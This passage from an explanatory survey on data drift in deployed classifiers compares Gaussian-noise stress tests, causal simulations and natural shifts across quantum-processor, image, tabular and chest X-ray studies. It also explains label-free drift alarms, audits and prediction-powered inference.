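2. They fit an equation for each variable that has such influences, which predicts it from them and adds random noise. The diagram and the equations together form a structural causal model, which can generate artificial respondents.
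3. They check that the artificial respondents resemble the real ones. The classifier's precision (the share of its "sought treatment" predictions that are right) is 0.796 on both.
4. They multiply one coefficient by 1 + δ, lower δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps, and test the frozen classifier on 500 new respondents at each step.

They weaken the coefficient that links interference with work to treatment. In their scenario, people still report that their condition interferes with work, but more of them try to help themselves instead of seeing a professional. Over the 20 steps, accuracy falls from 78.9% to 70.2%.

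For comparison, Lafrance and colleagues take the answers about interference and shuffle them between respondents, in a growing share of rows. Unlike Gaussian noise, shuffling keeps the overall distribution of the answers the same, but it also breaks the feature's links with the label and with the other features, as noise does.

| Step | Coefficient weakened by | Answers shuffled | Precision, weakened link | Precision, shuffled answers | Difference |
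|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 25% | 0.734 | 0.723 | +0.011 |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 0.707 | 0.701 | +0.005 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 75% | 0.656 | 0.617 | +0.039 |
| 20 | 50% | 100% | 0.688 | 0.545 | +0.143 |

Shuffling does more harm than weakening the link at 18 of the 20 steps. The paper's caption is confusing because it covers only negative differences, which mean that the weakened link did more harm, although most of the differences are positive. The two negative differences, −0.018 and −0.021, are smaller in magnitude than the standard error of a single precision figure, which is about 0.027 for 500 respondents.

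The large difference at the last step isn't very informative either, because that step apparently compares a full shuffle, which removes the link completely, with a coefficient that is only halved. A half shuffle seems a fairer match for a halved coefficient, and it gives nearly the same results. Precision is 0.701 with the half shuffle and 0.688 with the halved coefficient. Recall, the share of treatment seekers that the classifier finds, works out at 0.71 and 0.73 respectively.

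Lafrance and colleagues conclude that causal drift leads to a different and more realistic kind of failure. Precision and recall alone don't support this well, but causal drift and simulated noise affect the inputs differently. Treatment influences none of the other answers in the causal model, so weakening its equation changes the labels and leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. A frozen classifier's mean confidence depends only on that distribution. Lafrance and colleagues don't report confidence, but apart from sampling error it must have stayed flat while accuracy fell by almost nine points. Shuffling creates new combinations of answers, so it can change confidence. A developer might therefore find that confidence follows accuracy closely under shuffling or noise, and still get no warning of this drift.

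Monitors that compare inputs with earlier data have nothing to detect here. One alert that Lafrance and colleagues tried depends on the feature whose distribution has moved most. It went off at 14 of the 20 steps, and all 14 must have been false alarms. An alert based on precision worked, but only if labels arrived quickly. With labels a month late, it never went off during the simulated period of about five weeks.

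The causal method is mainly useful for finding out how much of a particular change a model can tolerate. Lafrance and colleagues set a minimum precision of 0.7, and the classifier fell below it when the link had weakened by about 35%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44% over 50 repetitions. Three alternative causal diagrams, one with a deliberately implausible arrow, gave similar figures of 30% to 40%. Halving the influence of each of the next four most important features never produced a lasting fall in precision below 0.7.

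All of this drift is modelled, however. Nobody observed the link weakening, and the simple equations assume that the survey included every common cause. The experiment shows that testing with simulated noise can miss a plausible kind of drift, but not how often it occurs.

### Three weeks of drift in quantum processors

The quantum-processor classifier of Ma and colleagues allows a comparison with drift that really happened. It is meant to let customers of a cloud service check which processor ran their job. Ma and colleagues collected 170 samples from three processors over about three weeks. They trained the classifier on the earliest 70% from each processor and tested it on the remaining 50 samples. It identified all 50 correctly, despite routine recalibrations and changes in the environment. Gaussian noise on the same 50 samples did much more damage:

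| Processor | Noise level σ | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TianYan-176 | 0 | 0.478 | 100% |
| | 2 | 0.043 | 72.5% |
| | 5 | −0.261 | 0% |
| LQMS-3 | 0 | 0.773 | 100% |
| | 2 | 0.569 | 100% |
| | 6 | 0.153 | 97.7% |
| | 10 | −0.021 | 40.0% |
| TianYan-287 | 0 | 0.335 | 100% |
| | 2 | 0.295 | 100% |
| | 10 | 0.250 | 100% |

Confidence here is 1 − D₁/D₂, where D₁ is the sample's distance to its claimed processor and D₂ is its distance to the nearest other processor. Ma and colleagues propose raising an alert when confidence drops below the level that 95% of unaltered samples exceed.

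On both processors where accuracy fell, confidence fell first. At σ = 1, about 42% of the TianYan-176 samples were below the alert level, and the classifier still got every one of them right. For LQMS-3, all samples were below it from σ = 2 to σ = 5, without a single error. The warning was much shorter for TianYan-176, whose accuracy collapsed between σ = 1 and σ = 3. (Another table in the paper gives 100% accuracy for the three processors together at σ = 2, which can't be right if TianYan-176 was at 72.5%, so the point where errors begin is uncertain.)

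The warning came before the error partly because of how confidence is defined. This classifier makes an error exactly when its confidence is zero or less, so a confidence that declines gradually has to pass the alert level first.

A bigger obstacle to using the result elsewhere is that the calculation needs the claimed identity. For an honest sample, the claim is the correct label, and most deployed classifiers have nothing like it. Without the claim, a monitor could only measure the margin in favour of the predicted processor. At σ = 5, the TianYan-176 samples have a mean confidence of −0.261, so they are typically 1.26 times as far from the correct processor as from the nearest other one, TianYan-287. The margin in favour of TianYan-287 is about 1 − 1/1.26 = 0.21. The margin would therefore shrink until about σ = 2 and then grow again, although accuracy had dropped to zero. Because TianYan-287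 has an alert level of only 0.171, a typical sample at σ = 5 would pass as normal.

Natural drift also affected the three processors differently. The median distance to a processor's own centre rose from 6.24 in the training data to 6.31 in the later data for TianYan-176, and from 5.80 to 8.32 for TianYan-287. By Ma and colleagues' formula for the effect of noise on distance, these increases are equivalent to noise of about σ = 0.13 and σ = 1.15. For LQMS-3 the distance fell from 8.42 to 6.88. No level of added noise can reproduce this fall, because noise only increases the expected distance. A single σ would therefore have been wrong for at least two of the three processors.

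Some of the apparent drift may come from the way the distances were fitted. For TianYan-287, the centre was fitted in 119 dimensions to only 18 training samples, which naturally lie closer to it than new samples do.

The study also can't show whether confidence gives early warning under natural drift, because accuracy never fell. Even with fifty correct answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

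### Natural shifts in photographs

Image classifiers have been tested on a much larger scale. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Many of these conditions used artificial damage, such as the noise, blur and fog of ImageNet-C. Others used unaltered photographs that differ from the usual test set, such as those in ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the original collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

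Models with higher accuracy on the standard images usually do better on all kinds of shifted images, so any two measures of robustness would appear related. Taori and colleagues correct for this. They take 78 ordinary models and fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on standard ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

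Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original images to 75% on the shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but the first may have higher effective robustness because the curve predicts lower shifted accuracy for a model that starts at 80%.

Among models with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. The correlation between robustness to deliberate attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

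Standard accuracy was a much better guide. Among the ordinary models, it accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. A developer choosing between such models could rank them by their accuracy at σ = 0 and would gain little from also testing them at higher noise levels.

The correlation of 0.24 is for an average over many corruptions, and some were more informative than others. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors of robustness on new photographs, but training on them didn't produce models with much effective robustness there. Training against attacks did help with neighbouring video frames, giving models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. However, the models based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the same network without the training.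 The clearest success for artificial changes was on pictures of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects, where training on heavily altered images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

These results are about accuracy and come from models built by 2020. They do not show whether the confidence gap under noise predicts the gap under natural shift. However, ensembles improved calibration both in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on artificially damaged photographs and in Roschewitz and colleagues' tests under natural shifts, so at least one conclusion about confidence seems to carry over.

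### Natural shifts in tables

People had checked the labels of these photographs, so the right answer for a given image hadn't changed. In tables of features, the right answer for the same feature values often does change, because the table leaves out something that affects the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied how often this happens in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses data on the US census, traffic accidents and taxi journeys, and includes 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations.

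Liu and colleagues split each loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. They compare a model's accuracy on the old and new data at feature values common in both, and attribute any drop there to concept shift. In 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift was the main cause in 80% of pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results section.

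| Task | Training and test population | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi journeys | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
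| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income (simulated shift) | mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The last column shows how well accuracy on the old population predicts accuracy on the new one across all the configurations. The prediction was nearly perfect for photographs, but in this table it is good only in the two rows where covariate shift dominates. For traffic accidents, a developer would have learned almost nothing from the models' accuracy in California about which one would do best in Oregon.

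Most of these comparisons, however, are between places, while drift is a change over time. Liu and colleagues note that, among the natural shifts they studied, covariate shift was prominent only in those over time, such as the 2010 to 2017 shift in the table. The 169 pairs are also ones where models lost a lot of accuracy. Concept shift was slight in five widely used comparisons between demographic groups, where a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest as a model trained for that group. The evidence that concept shift dominates is therefore stronger for models that move to a new state or city than for models that stay where they were trained.

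Added noise also changes the label probabilities, as the two-class example proves, but in a more limited way than real concept shift, which can move them anywhere. Independent noise makes the features less informative, which generally moves the probability of each label towards its overall frequency. In the income task, which is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, Liu and colleagues found large differences between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in management, business and education. A Californian teacher might have an 80% chance of earning more than $50,000, and a teacher with the same recorded features in Puerto Rico a 20% chance. If the average in California is 40%, noise would lower the Californian teacher's 80% towards 40% but not to 20%. Noise would also scatter the features, while a move to another economy can leave them unchanged.

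Developers can also test a tabular model on real shifts with ready-made benchmarks other than WhyShift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* offers 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift.

### When measurements become less precise

The noise test is still practical because it requires only one number, σ, whereas a causal simulation requires a diagram, equations and a scenario, and a natural shift requires a second labelled dataset. Any tester can repeat the noise test exactly and compare two models at the same σ. Ma and colleagues defend their use of Gaussian noise as a standard stress test, but acknowledge that it leaves out much of the complexity of real quantum noise. Taori and colleagues also call artificial shifts a good starting point.

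And sometimes noise is what actually happens. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, examined medical models whose users measure the inputs differently from the developers. A research study might average several blood-pressure readings under standard conditions, while a busy clinic takes one with whatever device is available. Luijken and colleagues describe the relation between the precise measurement X and the practical one W with a model that can be written as

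W = ψ + θX + ε

where ψ is a constant offset, θ stretches or shrinks the scale, and ε is random error with standard deviation σ. The noise test is the case ψ = 0 and θ = 1.

They analysed logistic regression with formulas and simulations. Differences in measurement could damage calibration, ranking and overall accuracy so much that a model might no longer be clinically useful. Their formula for ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, makes the effect of random error easy to see. If the error is the same in both classes,

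AUC = Φ(θ(m₁ − m₀) / √(θ²(s₁² + s₀²) + 2σ²))

where m₁ and m₀ are the class means of X, and s₁ and s₀ its standard deviations in each class. In the two-class example, noise with σ = 1 lowers the AUC from 0.921 to 0.841.

Replacing a poor instrument with a good one can also mislead a monitor that tracks confidence, because confidence can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a developer trains the two-class model on readings with σ = 1. The best model is then sigmoid(x), and its accuracy and mean confidence are both 76.0%. If the clinic later buys a precise instrument, accuracy rises to 84.1% but mean confidence falls to 73.5%, because the readings now lie closer to zero. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* covers such differences in measurement at the stage when a clinic puts a model into use.

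Knowing how accurate the instruments are also helps a tester choose σ. Suppose a single blood-pressure reading has a random error of 8 units, and the training data contain averages of three readings. Those averages have an error of 8/√3 = 4.6, so switching to single readings adds noise of √(8² − 4.6²) = 6.5. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 16 in the training data, this is σ = 0.41 on the standardised feature. A tester would add that amount to blood pressure and nothing to age, which the clinic records as accurately as before. The resulting accuracy is a forecast for a change that might really happen, which is hard to claim for σ = 2 on every feature.

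A worn sensor whose readings become more scattered would have the same effect as added noise. Sensors can also start to read consistently high or low, which added noise models poorly.

### Changes that independent noise doesn't imitate

**Constant offsets.** Luijken and colleagues give the example of a clinic that replaces its blood glucose monitor with one from another manufacturer. If every reading is now higher by the same amount, patients keep their order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the model's predictions do. In the two-class example, adding 1 to every reading lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9% and raises mean confidence to 85.9%. Noise with σ = 1 gives almost the same figures, 76.0% and 85.9%. But noise lowers accuracy equally in both classes, while the offset leaves the model right on 97.7% of the rows with label +1 and only 50% of those with label −1. Subtracting 1 from each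 reading undoes the offset completely, but the information lost to noise can't be recovered. A tester can imitate an offset by adding a constant to one feature at a time, then subtracting it instead.

Real drift can change several features together, as when inflation raises incomes, rents and loan amounts. If a model adds up 25 standardised features with equal weights, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each feature typically changes the total by about 5σ, because most of it cancels out. A shared change of σ in every feature changes the total by 25σ. If a model relies on ratios or differences between features, such as rent as a share of income, the shared change may cancel out and independent noise may do more harm. Using the same random draw for a whole group of features simulates shared changes more closely.

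**New populations.** When a bank starts to receive more applications from young people, the mix of applicants changes, but each application is still realistic. Added noise keeps the same people but makes their records less realistic. Liu and colleagues simulated a change of mix without altering any records. They trained on data in which 80% of people came from the younger group and tested on data in which 20% did. A tester with enough labelled data can do the same with any recorded characteristic.

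**Changed label meaning.** A lender might start to count a loan as in default after 60 days without payment instead of 90. The applications look the same, but more of them are now labelled "default". No change to the features can imitate this, so the tester has to leave them alone and apply the new definition to the old records. Accuracy may then fall, but confidence cannot change because the classifier receives the same inputs.

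## Drift alarms without labels: Gaussian-noise tests and a chest X-ray model

Almost all the tests described so far need labelled data. Once a classifier is in use, its owner has its inputs and outputs but often few or no labels. A drift alarm compares recent inputs or outputs with older ones and goes off when they differ by more than chance would explain. These alarms detect heavy Gaussian noise and many other changes, but they also go off for harmless changes and miss some harmful ones. For example, when COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group, an alarm detected the change in the group's chest X-rays while the classifier's measured performance stayed about the same. Checking whether accuracy has fallen still requires labels, although a few hundred may be enough.

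### Late, costly and missing labels

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that the label for a medical model's prediction, an outcome or diagnosis, may only become known days, weeks or months later. If a model predicts what will happen in three months, the accuracy measured in October is for predictions made in July.

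Other labels are expensive. Social media companies have the text of billions of comments a day, but a person must read a comment to label it definitively as problematic or not, as Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) note in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*.

Some labels never exist. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan, an employer sees the work of only the applicants it hires, and a hospital gets test results only for the patients it tests. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies this problem, known as selective labels, which can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are low-risk and half are high-risk, and the bank approves 90% of the low-risk group and 10% of the high-risk group. If the model is right on 95% of low-risk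 applicants and 65% of high-risk ones, its accuracy over all applicants is 80%. Among the approved applicants, the only ones with labels, its accuracy is 92%.

Ulichney and Coston correct for this by weighting each labelled case by one divided by its probability of having a label. In the example, each approved high-risk applicant counts ten times and each approved low-risk applicant 1.11 times, which brings the estimate back to 80%. A second weight adjusts for differences between the old population and the new one. The correction requires that approval depended only on recorded features, that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, and that P(y | x) is the same in both populations. If the bank refuses every applicant of a certain kind, weighting cannot estimate the model's accuracy on them.

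### How an alarm works

A drift alarm compares a recent sample with a reference sample, usually from a period when the model worked well. A statistical test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The alarm usually goes off when the p-value is below 0.05.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single quantity. For every possible value, it compares the share of each sample at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. Suppose a monitor has the confidence of 200 reference predictions and 200 recent ones:

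| Confidence at or below | Reference sample | Recent sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 9% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 21% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 41% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 62% | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

If no value between these rows gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.16. For samples of n and m values, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which is 0.136 here. The statistic exceeds this threshold, so the alarm goes off, with a p-value of about 0.012.

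With only 50 predictions in each sample, the threshold would be 0.27 and the same difference wouldn't trigger the alarm. With 20,000 in each, the threshold would be 0.014, and a difference of 1.5 percentage points would trigger it. A low p-value therefore doesn't mean that the change is large, and it is even weaker evidence about accuracy.

A model with many features needs many such tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, each test then needs a p-value below about 0.00006. An alternative is one test for all features together, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much more similar rows are within each sample than between the two samples. To get a p-value, the monitor pools the samples, splits them at random many times,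 and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the original one.

### Detecting Gaussian noise

The monitor also has to choose what to compare. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several options on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

- the raw pixels
- compressed versions of the images, such as 32 principal components or the output of an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers)
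- the ten class probabilities that an image classifier gives
- only the class that it predicts
- the accuracy of a second classifier, trained to tell old images from new ones

Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of shift, including rotated images, missing digits and deliberate attacks. For three of the ten, they added Gaussian noise with σ = 1, 10 or 100 to 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images. They don't give the units of σ, which are presumably pixel values from 0 to 255. In that case, σ = 10 is about as strong as the mildest noise in the damaged versions of CIFAR-10 that Ovadia and colleagues used, and σ = 100 is about as strong as the heaviest noise in ImageNet-C. Rabanser and colleagues ran each test on between 10 and 10,000 new images and repeated it on five random splits of the data.

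The table shows the share of runs in which tests on the class probabilities detected the noise. Each figure appears to combine 30 runs (two datasets, three proportions of noisy images and five splits).

| Noise level σ | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| 100 | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |

At σ = 1, the detection rate is almost the same as the 5% expected from false alarms alone. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because if the noise leaves nearly every output unchanged and the old labels still hold, accuracy can't have changed much.

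Comparing the class probabilities worked best overall. Averaged over all the simulated shifts, the detection rates were:

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of an untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
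| Second classifier (old or new image) | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These figures come from testing each number separately with a Bonferroni correction, except for the last two methods, which give only one result to test. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the separate tests did about as well as MMD. This is convenient for owners of existing models, because their models already produce class probabilities and the monitor needs no extra network.

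With 100 images, the same method detected 25% of the shifts that affected a tenth of the images, but 64% of those that affected all of them. An owner who expects a few damaged inputs among many normal ones is probably better off checking each input individually, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

Reducing the output to the predicted class loses a lot of information. In the two-class example, the model predicts +1 for half the rows at every noise level. A test on the predicted classes would therefore detect no change while accuracy fell from 84% to 54%.

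### Testing the distribution of confidence

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, reduce the output to a single number, the model's confidence, so their method works for any kind of input and has only one quantity to test. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with one digit left out, then fed it a stream of 2,000 images in batches of 20. The missing digit appeared only in the second half of the stream, either suddenly or in a gradually growing share. The classifier always gets these images wrong because the missing digit isn't among its classes.

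They were mainly concerned with false alarms from repeated testing. A monitor that tests one batch at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests 81 independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸¹ = 98.4%. In a simulation with 81 overlapping samples, where each new sample contained the old one, the chance was still 23%.

Their solution is a change point model. After each new prediction, it splits the history in two at every possible point and finds the split with the largest difference between the two parts. It then compares this difference with a threshold that rises over time. The user chooses the average number of predictions between false alarms, which determines the thresholds. False alarms in the first half of the stream stayed close to the intended 5% with a test that compares whole distributions, but were about 10% with one that compares only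 mean confidence. Two simpler methods without rising thresholds had far more false alarms. The change point models rarely missed the new digit, but they took longer to detect it when its share was only a quarter or grew slowly.

After an alarm, the method also shows the user up to ten images from the confidence ranges that have become more common. In many runs, at least 60% of these images showed the new digit, so a person could quickly see what had changed.

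Ackerman and colleagues found that the classifier could be more confident on the digit it had never seen than on familiar ones. An alarm that goes off only when mean confidence falls would miss both this and the rising confidence in the two-class example. A test for any change in the distribution of confidence can detect both. At σ = 2 in the two-class example, the largest difference between the old and new distributions is 0.26, which is above the threshold of 0.19 for two samples of 100. The alarm would usually go off, but the person monitoring the classifier might well mistake the higher confidence for an improvement.

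### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

A drift alarm can correctly detect a change in the data even when accuracy stays the same. In the Frouros example from the first section, noise on two uninformative features left a decision tree's accuracy at 92.8%. If such a feature is normally distributed, adding noise with the same standard deviation produces a Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference of about 0.083. With 3,000 rows in each sample, the threshold corrected for testing five features is about 0.042, so the alarm would almost certainly go off.

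Rabanser and colleagues found two such cases in image data. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. Their tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier was about as accurate as before. The tests also detected a difference between the standard MNIST training and test sets, a split that researchers usually treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, a real but harmless difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

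Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in ways that can't affect their predictions. The last layer of each classifier calculates each output as a weighted sum of 1,024 features. If an output were simply the sum of two features, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave it unchanged. With 1,024 features and 18 outputs, the features can move in many directions without changing any output. Badea and colleagues moved the features of 2,000 images in such a direction, at three strengths for each classifier. An alarm that monitored the internal features went off in all six tests, while one that monitored five of the outputs did not go off in any.

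They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and Gaussian noise. With 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, the feature alarm went off in 97% of cases and the output alarm in 52%. But the feature alarm's signal predicted how much the probabilities worsened, as measured by the Brier score, no better than a simple average from other kinds of damage. The change in the mean predicted probabilities predicted this with about half the error. For losses in ROC-AUC, a measure based on the internal features predicted best. An owner therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing what to monitor.

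These results call for some caution because neither classifier reached the mean ROC-AUC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance as their quality standard (the two scored 0.733 and 0.714). They repeated the experiment with two other networks that did meet it, and the feature alarm again went off for every change that left the outputs alone. But it missed all six changes that deliberately shifted the outputs, so it isn't simply more sensitive than the output alarm, which detected the four larger ones.

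Concept shift can cause the opposite error, in which the model gets worse but no alarm goes off. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, concept shift lowered accuracy without changing the inputs, so no test on inputs, outputs or confidence could have detected it, however many rows the test used.

### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested drift alarms on 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. The X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. Kore and colleagues took a neural network pre-trained on another hospital's images and trained it further on 10,000 local ones from the first half of 2016. The network gave each image a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

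In the spring of 2020, X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19, hazy or dense patches in both lungs, quickly went from uncommon to frequent. Public health rules also reduced the number of patients with other illnesses. Kore and colleagues write that both changes were obvious to radiologists.

The network's ROC-AUC, averaged over the 14 findings it was trained to recognise, stayed roughly constant through the first wave of the pandemic, so on average it ranked patients for those findings about as well as before. But ROC-AUC doesn't measure overconfidence, and Kore and colleagues don't report the confidence gap during the pandemic. The list of findings also predates COVID-19, so the network couldn't identify the new disease, and this didn't lower its ROC-AUC.

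A computer program, rather than experts, produced the study's labels by extracting them from the radiologists' written reports, which is the only practical way to label 239,235 images. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such programs too. If doctors start to describe patients differently, the labels may become less accurate, and these errors could hide a fall in the model's performance.

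They tried three alarms, all using MMD. One compared the images after an autoencoder had compressed each to 512 numbers. Another compared the network's 14 output probabilities, and the third combined the two. For the pandemic, the main results cover only the combined alarm. It compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with 30 days between them, and extended the periods when there were too few patients. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

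Because both periods moved forward, the alarm compared each month with one about two months earlier. Once COVID-19 patients were common in both, the difference would shrink and the alarm would stop, even though the network was still receiving X-rays from patients unlike those of 2016. Checking whether the data still resemble the training data also requires a fixed reference sample.

The 500 images were enough because the pandemic changed the X-rays a lot. Kore and colleagues also simulated milder changes by replacing part of the recent sample with patients from a single group:

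| Change | Images in each sample | Result for the combined alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First wave of COVID-19 | 500 | detected, with a delay |
| More men | 500 | not detected, even with half of the sample replaced |
| More men | 4,000 | detected with 40% replaced |
| More patients aged 18 to 35 | 4,000 | detected with 5% replaced |
| More patients aged 65 or over | 4,000 | detected with 30% replaced |
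| More inpatients | 4,000 | detected with 30% replaced |

The difference between age groups is partly due to their sizes. Patients aged 18 to 35 made up 6% of the total, so replacing 5% of the sample with them nearly doubles their share, to 10.7%. Patients aged 65 or over already made up 62%, and replacing 30% of the sample with more of them raises their share to only 73%. But size doesn't explain everything, because the alarm detected an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than one in outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues don't know why, and worry that alarms could be less reliable for some groups of patients than for others.

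The alarm on the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, which agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' results. ROC-AUC stayed fairly stable in most of the simulated changes. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but scores for single findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately would reveal these larger changes, but it is noisy and takes a lot of attention.

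Sample size can make an alarm impractical. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, so its alarm would come too late to prevent much harm. Testing more often with fewer images makes the alarm less sensitive and adds false alarms. Kore and colleagues didn't correct for repeated tests. With independent monthly tests at the 5% level and no correction, 46% of years without drift would have at least one false alarm.

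### What official bodies recommend

Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm to decide when to collect labels, and they call for guidance on what a hospital should do once the alarm goes off. Official bodies have so far mostly asked questions. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, issued a request for comment in 2025, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. It asked how developers and hospitals identify and manage performance drift, for example by detecting changes in inputs and outputs. The FDA says the document doesn't set out regulatory expectations. The topics include expert review of a device's results after deployment, according to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

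Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a broader report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. They list drift detection among the challenges and describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent". Their open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automatic checks with human ones, and practitioners repeatedly asked them for more guidance. The report is mainly about generative AI and records problems instead of recommending a particular test or number of labels, so an owner still has to make those choices.

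### Labelling a small random sample

The most direct remedy is an audit, in which experts label a random sample of recent predictions and count how many are right. If 160 of 200 are right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028 and a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points (74.5% to 85.5%). At five minutes per label, 200 labels take about 17 hours of expert time.

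An audit of this size would reveal a fall from 95% to 80%, but it couldn't distinguish 80% from 84%. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 1,540 labels. The interval hardly depends on how many predictions the model makes, so 200 labels are about as informative for a million predictions as for ten thousand. Unlike a drift alarm, an audit can detect concept shift, provided that the experts' labels are correct, so audits are worth running on a regular schedule and not only after an alarm.

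The sample has to be random and recent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that look most unlike the old data. This efficiently shows whether the model fails on those images, but it would underestimate overall accuracy if the model does worse on them. Kore and colleagues warn about samples with fixed proportions. Suppose a model is right on 92% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital always audits 90 men and 10 women because its patients used to be 90% men. If women now make up 90% of patients, the model's true accuracy is about 81%, but the audit still gives about 91%.

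Prediction-powered inference, a method that dates from 2023, gets more out of the same labels by also using the model's outputs on unlabelled cases. Zou and colleagues give a general version of it. To estimate accuracy, the owner can treat the model's confidence as a prediction of whether it is right. The formula then becomes

estimate = accuracy in the audit + ω × (mean confidence on all predictions − mean confidence in the audit)

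where ω is a weight that the owner calculates from the audit. Suppose accuracy in the audit is 80%, mean confidence in the audit is 92%, and mean confidence on all 10,000 predictions is 90%. The audit seems to contain slightly more easy cases than the whole. With ω = 1, the estimate is 80% + (90% − 92%) = 78%. This is the same as taking the mean confidence on all predictions and subtracting the confidence gap of 12 points found in the audit.

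The model doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, because the audit measures the gap. What matters is how strongly confidence correlates with being right. The best weight is the covariance between the two divided by the variance of confidence, which equals 1 for a calibrated model. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is that of the plain audit multiplied by

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation, n the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. In large samples, the result is therefore never less precise than the audit alone.

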